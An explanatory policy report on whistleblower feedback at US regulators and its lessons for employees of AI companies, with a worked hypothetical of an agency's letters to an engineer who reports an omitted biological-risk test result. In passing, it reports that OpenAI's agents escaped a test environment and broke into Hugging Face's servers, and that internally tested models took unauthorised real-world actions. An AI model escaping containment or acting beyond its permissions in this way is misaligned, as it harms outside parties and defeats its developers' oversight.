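The IRS and the FCA both work under a criminal ban on disclosing confidential information. The FCA decided that its existing law allowed it to send whistleblowers fuller letters when it closes a case, while the 2019 law specifies exactly what the IRS must tell them and when. A whistleblower can therefore tell more easily whether the IRS has broken its duty. But the existence of this duty does not show that the notices have left audits unharmed or encouraged better reports.

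### Reading and answering the investigation report

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) gives some whistleblowers much more than a letter. If a nurse at a federal hospital reports that staff are reusing disposable equipment, the OSC has 45 days by law to decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that the nurse is right about a serious problem, such as a breach of the law or a specific danger to public health. The OSC does not conduct its own investigation.

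If the OSC decides that there is, it refers the matter to the head of the department that runs the hospital. The department must investigate and return a signed report within 60 days, unless the OSC allows more time. The report must explain how the department investigated, summarise the evidence, list any violations and describe what the department has done or will do about them.

The nurse then gets a copy of the report and has 15 days to comment. The nurse's comments matter because the department is in effect investigating itself, the same conflict of interest that POGO criticised at nuclear plants. The nurse would notice if investigators had visited the wrong ward or interviewed only managers, which an outsider might miss. The OSC considers whether the report is complete and its findings appear reasonable, then sends it to the president and Congress with the nurse's comments. It also keeps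 a public file of these reports, leaving out anything the law requires it to keep secret.

The nurse does not receive the report if the department finds evidence of a crime and refers it to the attorney general. The OSC generally needs the nurse's consent to reveal their identity, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or an imminent crime.

If the OSC decides not to refer the case, the nurse has a legal right to be told why. The OSC must also tell them where else they could take it, which keeps them within official channels.

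The scheme depends on the OSC being willing to criticise other parts of the government, and the office became less independent in 2025. In February President Trump dismissed its head, Hampton Dellinger, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect in March, and he then dropped the case. Federal employees may still have the same right to read and answer a report, but they may reasonably wonder whether an office whose head the president can dismiss will reject a department's weak report.

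### What the three schemes have in common

| | NRC | IRS | OSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | The agency's written procedures | Federal law | Federal law |
| While the case is open | A letter at least every 180 days | Notices of referral and payment, and answers to written requests | Notice of whether it will refer the case, with reasons if not |
| At the end | Findings on each concern | Reasons for the size of a reward, on request in large cases | The full investigation report, with a right to comment |
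| Main exceptions | Security, pending penalties, criminal cases | Serious harm to tax administration | Evidence of a crime sent to prosecutors |
| What the public sees | Totals for each plant | Little about individual cases | Many of the reports, with comments |

Each of the three agencies sets a minimum amount of information to give whistleblowers and lists the situations in which it can say less. The FCA and the SEC normally disclose nothing about an open case.

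The staff time needed for the NRC's scheme is easier to estimate than its benefits. Travers put the average follow-up of a report at about 50 hours, nearly all of which the NRC would presumably spend even if it never wrote to anyone. He also estimated that surveying every whistleblower would take 1,740 staff hours a year, of which 240 were for reading critical replies and 1,500 were for re-examining about 30 cases.

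The NRC's total staff time on reports fell from about 64,000 hours in 1998 to 32,500 in 2002, although it kept sending its letters. It saved time partly by checking concerns during inspections it had already planned, and partly by asking companies to do more of the checking. Relying more on companies may not be worth the time it saves if whistleblowers do not trust their employers to investigate.

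The number of tips is the biggest obstacle to the SEC copying the NRC. The SEC received almost 100 times as many whistleblower tips in its 2024 fiscal year as the NRC received reports in 2024. If an individual closing letter took two hours to write, the SEC would need about 50,000 hours a year to answer every tip. At the working hours Travers assumed, that is about 40 full-time staff, similar to the 30 to 50 people who the SEC's critics say sift the tips now. The SEC could greatly reduce this work by sending most people a short standard refusal and writing individual letters only for reports its staff had investigated.

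## What this means for employees of AI companies

No published figures show how often employees of AI companies report dangers to a government agency, or what they do if it doesn't answer. The evidence, mostly interviews, open letters and public disputes, suggests that some of these employees fear retaliation and some doubt that a report would achieve anything. Feedback might reduce that doubt but cannot do much about the fear of retaliation.

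### What is known about these employees

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, has interviewed current and former staff of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, many of those interviewed did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting channel. AIWI also found that employees suspected that reporting would be ineffective, or even a trap that would make their working lives harder. One former employee claimed that managers automatically learned who had taken the whistleblowing training.

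AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it does not say how many people it interviewed. Its interviews are therefore evidence that some employees of AI companies expect reporting to be futile, but not of how common this belief is. They also don't show whether the belief comes from experience of ignored reports, which did not seem to be the main cause among Australian public employees.

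A survey that AIWI designed with Coventry University could provide better evidence. AIWI invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer anonymously. AIWI was still recruiting participants in June 2026 and has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The survey's listed topics include barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, but not feedback. Participants can skip any question, including the one about where they work, so it may be hard to tell whether staff are more discouraged at one company than at another.

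In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

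These complaints were about permission to speak, so a regulator's reply would not have resolved them. OpenAI backed down over the equity only after press coverage, and its employees may have learned from this that publicity can change the company's decisions.

Official channels have also worked for some people. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* collects six named cases and 16 anonymous reports from AI and large technology companies. One person's reports to American regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles, and another's testimony shaped laws in the EU and the UK. AIWI chose cases that make good stories, so we can't tell from them which route works more often.

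A journalist writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually approach the media as a last resort, and that almost all have already tried an official channel without success. This fits the claim that unanswered reports lead people to the press, but journalists rarely meet the whistleblowers who gave up or got a good answer.

Some public warnings also concern matters that no agency could investigate and close. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. An agency could tell an employee the outcome of a report about a missing safety test, but it could hardly do the same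 for a warning about the direction of a whole industry.

### Fear of retaliation and expected futility

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That summer, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in.

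OpenAI says the three broke its rules. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

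The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. In their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny leaking to the press and maintain that they acted within the norms of their jobs.

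OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The case offers some evidence about fear but none about feedback, because in neither account was anyone waiting for a reply to a whistleblowing report. According to the letter, remaining employees are now "afraid to speak", and nobody knows which contacts with outside experts could get them fired. This is the researchers' impression of their former colleagues, not a survey, but it is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals, because even employees who believe OpenAI may wonder which contacts are allowed.

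The lack of an explanation probably made things worse. Korbak and colleagues describe rumours about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, as a regulator does for an investigation. In both cases, people guess at what they haven't been told, and their guesses may be less favourable than the truth.

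An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows why employees may not trust legal protection either. In January 2026, the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

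California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, makes retaliation easier to prove. According to FindLaw's text of the law, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues. These measures address fear of retaliation directly, whereas a regulator's letter can at most explain how the agency will protect the whistleblower's identity.

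Feedback has a better chance of convincing employees that reporting isn't futile. An employee who has heard that a regulator checked a colleague's report has some reason to think it would check theirs. But an employee who expects to lose their job may stay silent even if they are certain the regulator would act. One AIWI interviewee expected using official channels to have "subtle, indirect consequences", which are even harder to prove than a dismissal. Feedback might persuade people who feel safe reporting but expect nothing to happen, like some of the NHS staff surveyed. Nobody has measured how many such people work at AI companies.

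Speaking up as a group can make people feel safer. Fortune (2026) took a July 2026 letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies as a sign of growing concern about the technology. It is much harder for a company to punish 1,300 people than one. But a whistleblower with evidence about a particular test usually can't speak up as part of a large group, because only a few people know about it.

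### What current channels promise

SB 53 sets the strictest timetable for replies, but it applies to companies rather than government agencies. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of advanced AI in California to offer an internal channel that employees can use anonymously. The company must send the whistleblower a monthly update on the status of its investigation and any action taken in response. The NRC's status letters can be six months apart.

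The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and doesn't specify how detailed an update must be, so a company could perhaps write "the review is continuing" every month for a year. However, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. A director who saw four identical responses could ask why. To update an anonymous whistleblower, the company also needs some technical arrangement, such as a web portal where the whistleblower logs in with a code.

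SB 53 protects employees only when they report violations of the law itself or specific, substantial dangers from a "catastrophic risk". Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* puts the threshold for such a risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees who qualify, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law if they report something illegal.

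Employees can also take these concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The section that protects them when they do this doesn't require either office to reply. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the reports the office has reviewed. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the summary must be anonymised and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The reports are exempt from public records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The exemption protects whistleblowers, but it makes the summary one of the few ways other employees can learn whether reporting works.

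In September 2026, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal. FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes promises of confidentiality and anonymity but mentions no promise to reply. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety measures and quickly report incidents. These disclosures to the public and the state could make public some of what a whistleblower wants to know, but they are not feedback on the whistleblower's report.

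The best-known federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal so far because it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. They also praise its standard of reasonable belief, its protection for both internal and external reports, and its ban on forcing disputes into private arbitration. The strengths they list do not include a duty to reply to the employee who reports. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article, founded AIWI, so the article and AIWI's research are not independent of each other.

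| Channel | Who would reply | Feedback promised |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal report | The company | Monthly updates on the investigation and any action |
| SB 53, report to the attorney general | The state | None in the section that protects the report |
| New York attorney general's portal | The state | None mentioned in coverage of the launch |
| EU AI Office's tool | The AI Office | Receipt within 7 working days, competence within 14, feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
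| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Not applicable | None among the main provisions its supporters list |
| OpenAI and xAI policies, July 2025 | The company | No timelines |

OpenAI and xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, that their policies set no specific timelines for acknowledging reports, sending updates or resolving cases. The strictest answer they could have chosen was acknowledgement within seven days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to go to a regulator if the company missed a deadline.

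The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. None scored above 3 for its investigation process and standards, and four scored 0, although some companies scored 10 on other items. Low scores may partly reflect secrecy, because few companies had published a policy at the time.

Some policies have improved since then. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. AIWI had advised OpenAI on the changes, so it was partly judging its own suggestions. Anthropic has also published its policy. But when AIWI rated six companies on transparency, none published what happened to the reports it received, so employees had no published results to show whether reports were usually handled as the policies said.

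Research on AI whistleblowing also rarely covers feedback. Beri and Baker group their ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office under five headings: financial rewards, protection, anonymity, processing tips, and messaging and advice. None of the five is a duty to reply. They argue that an office that processes tips well will attract more of them, but this can only happen if potential whistleblowers find out how well it processes them. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* comes slightly closer to a duty to reply by proposing an office that would receive, process and "perhaps" respond to disclosures.

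### How AI companies differ from banks and nuclear plants

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so small details can identify a whistleblower. Suppose 40 people at a company tested a model for biological risks, and nine of them know that one result is missing from the company's official summary. If investigators ask for that result, the company has nine suspects, but if they ask for every biological test of its last three models, it has at least 40. The broader request is slower to answer but much safer for the source.

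The same problem weakens some of the substitutes for individual feedback. The FCA can describe a case at "a foreign exchange firm" without identifying it, because there are many such firms. Describing a case at "a developer of advanced AI" would narrow it to a few companies. California's annual summary could also reveal too much if the attorney general had received only two or three reports. An agency could combine several years or publish ranges, but employees would learn less, so the agency has more reason to write to each whistleblower individually.

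An AI agency may also receive serious reports that it has no power to act on. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing that it could help someone make biological weapons if they put some effort into getting around its safeguards. Unless the company broke a law, California's general whistleblower statute would not protect an employee who reported this. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting reports of catastrophic danger even when no law was broken. But protecting the report does not give the attorney general the power to stop the release.

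This makes an early message about the agency's powers especially important. Such a message mostly saves time in finance, but at an AI company it could keep an employee from waiting months for a recall that no official can order. The agency could name another body that might act, or explain which part of the report falls within the agency's own powers, such as a false statement in a safety document. It should also be careful about encouraging people to send more evidence. According to LawAI, federal law gives immunity for passing trade secrets to officials in confidence only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sends confidential files about a danger that breaks no law may have less protection than they think.

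Deadlines designed for other industries can be too slow for AI companies. Suppose a company plans to release a model six weeks after an employee reports it to the EU's AI Office. Under the office's timetable, the employee should get an acknowledgement in the second week and learn by about the end of the third whether the office has authority to handle the report. Feedback on what the office has done or plans to do might not arrive until seven weeks after the release. An employee who reported internally under SB 53 would get only one monthly update from the company before the release.

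A fixed three-month limit is a reasonable maximum, but an AI agency should also ask when the danger will arise and plan to send the whistleblower at least one message before then. The agency can't always use the release date as the deadline, because a model can do harm inside the company before it is released. The models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face. Even six weeks may be too long for an employee who reports a danger of that kind to wait for a message.

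Employees of AI companies often hold shares or options, so news of an investigation may be worth money to them. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic was presenting its planned share offering to investors, the Federal Trade Commission demanded that the company's executives testify in a consumer protection investigation. An employee who learned of such a demand privately might have been tempted to sell shares, or unsure whether selling was legal.

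The whistleblower may already have inside information, because the danger they reported could affect the share price. A letter confirming an investigation would give them more. An agency could avoid this by letting them choose between routine updates only and fuller ones that they agree to keep confidential and not trade on. The IRS already requires the whistleblowers it informs to keep what they learn secret, and the NRC lets people decline its letters.

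### An engineer reports a withheld test result

In a hypothetical case, an engineer's tests show that a new model gives effective help with making a biological weapon once a user gets around its safeguards. The company must send the government a summary of such tests, and the engineer discovers that this result is missing. They report the omission internally and get two monthly updates saying that the review is continuing. Six weeks before the launch, they write to a government agency, also imaginary, that can demand test records and penalise a company for an incomplete summary but cannot block a launch.

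The agency could send four messages, with wording along these lines:

| Stage | What it could write | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt, within two days | "We have your report and two documents. We understand your concern to be that a test result is missing from the company's summary. Please tell us if this is wrong. We have noted the planned launch date." | Any view on whether the report is true, and whether anyone else has reported the company |
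| After assessment, within two weeks | "Incomplete summaries are within our powers. Blocking a launch is not, so a launch would not mean that we had closed your case. We will write again before the planned date." | Whether or when it will contact the company, and whom it may question |
| While the case is open, before the launch and then monthly | "Your case is still open. Which version of the model did you test? We will write again by 1 June, even if we have no news." | What colleagues have said, which records it has obtained, and any penalty it is considering |
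| Closure | "We compared the summary with the company's test records. It left out a result that it should have included, and it has now corrected the summary. You can send us objections or new evidence." | Technical details of the danger, other people's evidence, and trade secrets the engineer did not already know |

The agency's first message should restate the engineer's concern, as the NRC does, because a misunderstanding could use up most of the six weeks. The agency might think the engineer wants it to judge whether the model is safe, when the report is about a missing document. The agency should also send the message through a portal rather than to a work account, because work email can reach the wrong person. Wang describes receiving an executive's emails in her own inbox after a request to remove her access had failed.

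The sentence about the launch is probably the most important. The engineer will see the model go on sale and, without a warning, would reasonably conclude that the agency had ignored them. They might call a journalist that day. The warning concerns only the agency's powers, so it would be the same for every company and reveals nothing about the investigation.

The third message includes a question, which helps both the agency and the engineer. Engineers often know more than officials about how a test worked, and in one of the FCA cases the regulator never asked for the evidence a whistleblower had offered. The agency has to word such questions carefully. "Which version did you test?" reveals little, but "Did your manager see the result before 4 March?" would reveal to the engineer whom investigators suspect.

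Closure is harder if the agency doesn't confirm the allegation. It might find that the company had repeated the test, discovered a mistake in the first one and reported the second result. The agency could tell the engineer that it had checked why the summary left out the first result and was satisfied with the explanation. Mentioning the repeat test would be better, because the engineer could then point out if that test had used a weaker version of the model. Whether the agency can mention it depends on what the engineer already knew about the test and what the law allows.

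An AI agency may have to keep details of a biological danger secret whether or not it confirms the report. It could follow the NRC's rule for security concerns and decide how much to disclose as if the report were true. It would need to tell the engineer about this rule in its first message, because otherwise a closing letter without a conclusion would seem dismissive.

### Objections to promising a reply

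Letters take time that staff could spend on investigations, and an AI agency may have few people who understand the technology. But it would probably receive far fewer reports than the SEC, because the industry has few leading companies. If it received 300 a year, slightly more than the NRC received in 2024, and sent four letters in each case at two hours a letter, the letters would take 2,400 hours, or about two full-time staff at 1,250 hours each. Specialists would have to check some of the letters, but the routine ones about receipt and timing need little expertise. The estimate would be far too low if the agency opened its portal to everyone with a complaint about a chatbot. In that case, it should send most of those people a short standard reply.

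According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. This objection applies mainly to employees' reports to the government rather than to the government's replies. The four messages above contain almost nothing about the company that the engineer didn't already know. LawAI suggests that a formal government channel could partly address the industry's concern, because officials could handle sensitive material securely.

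A more serious risk is that the whistleblower shows the agency's letter to a journalist or that the company finds it. Agency staff should therefore write every letter as if the company will read it. The first two messages are fairly safe if the company already knows there is a whistleblower, but either could expose the engineer if it doesn't. Secure delivery reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the agency should let whistleblowers choose to check a portal themselves instead of receiving notifications.

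An agency may also make promises it can't keep. Silence is more damaging after a promise to reply, so a new office that promised replies but had a backlog could lose trust faster than one that had promised nothing. It should promise only what it controls, which includes when it will next write and whether it will explain its powers, but not how long an investigation will take, whether the company will delay a launch or whether the whistleblower will keep their job. It could begin with the first two messages and add the others once it has met its deadlines for a year.

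Better letters could also keep people in official channels when those channels are failing. If the agency can't stop a dangerous launch, a considerate monthly update might keep the engineer waiting when a public warning would do more good. The agency can reduce this risk by stating its limits bluntly, as in the second message. It could also refer the engineer to independent legal advice, including advice on when the law protects public disclosure. Some whistleblowers would then go to the press sooner than if the agency had been vague, and an agency that wants to be trusted has to accept that.
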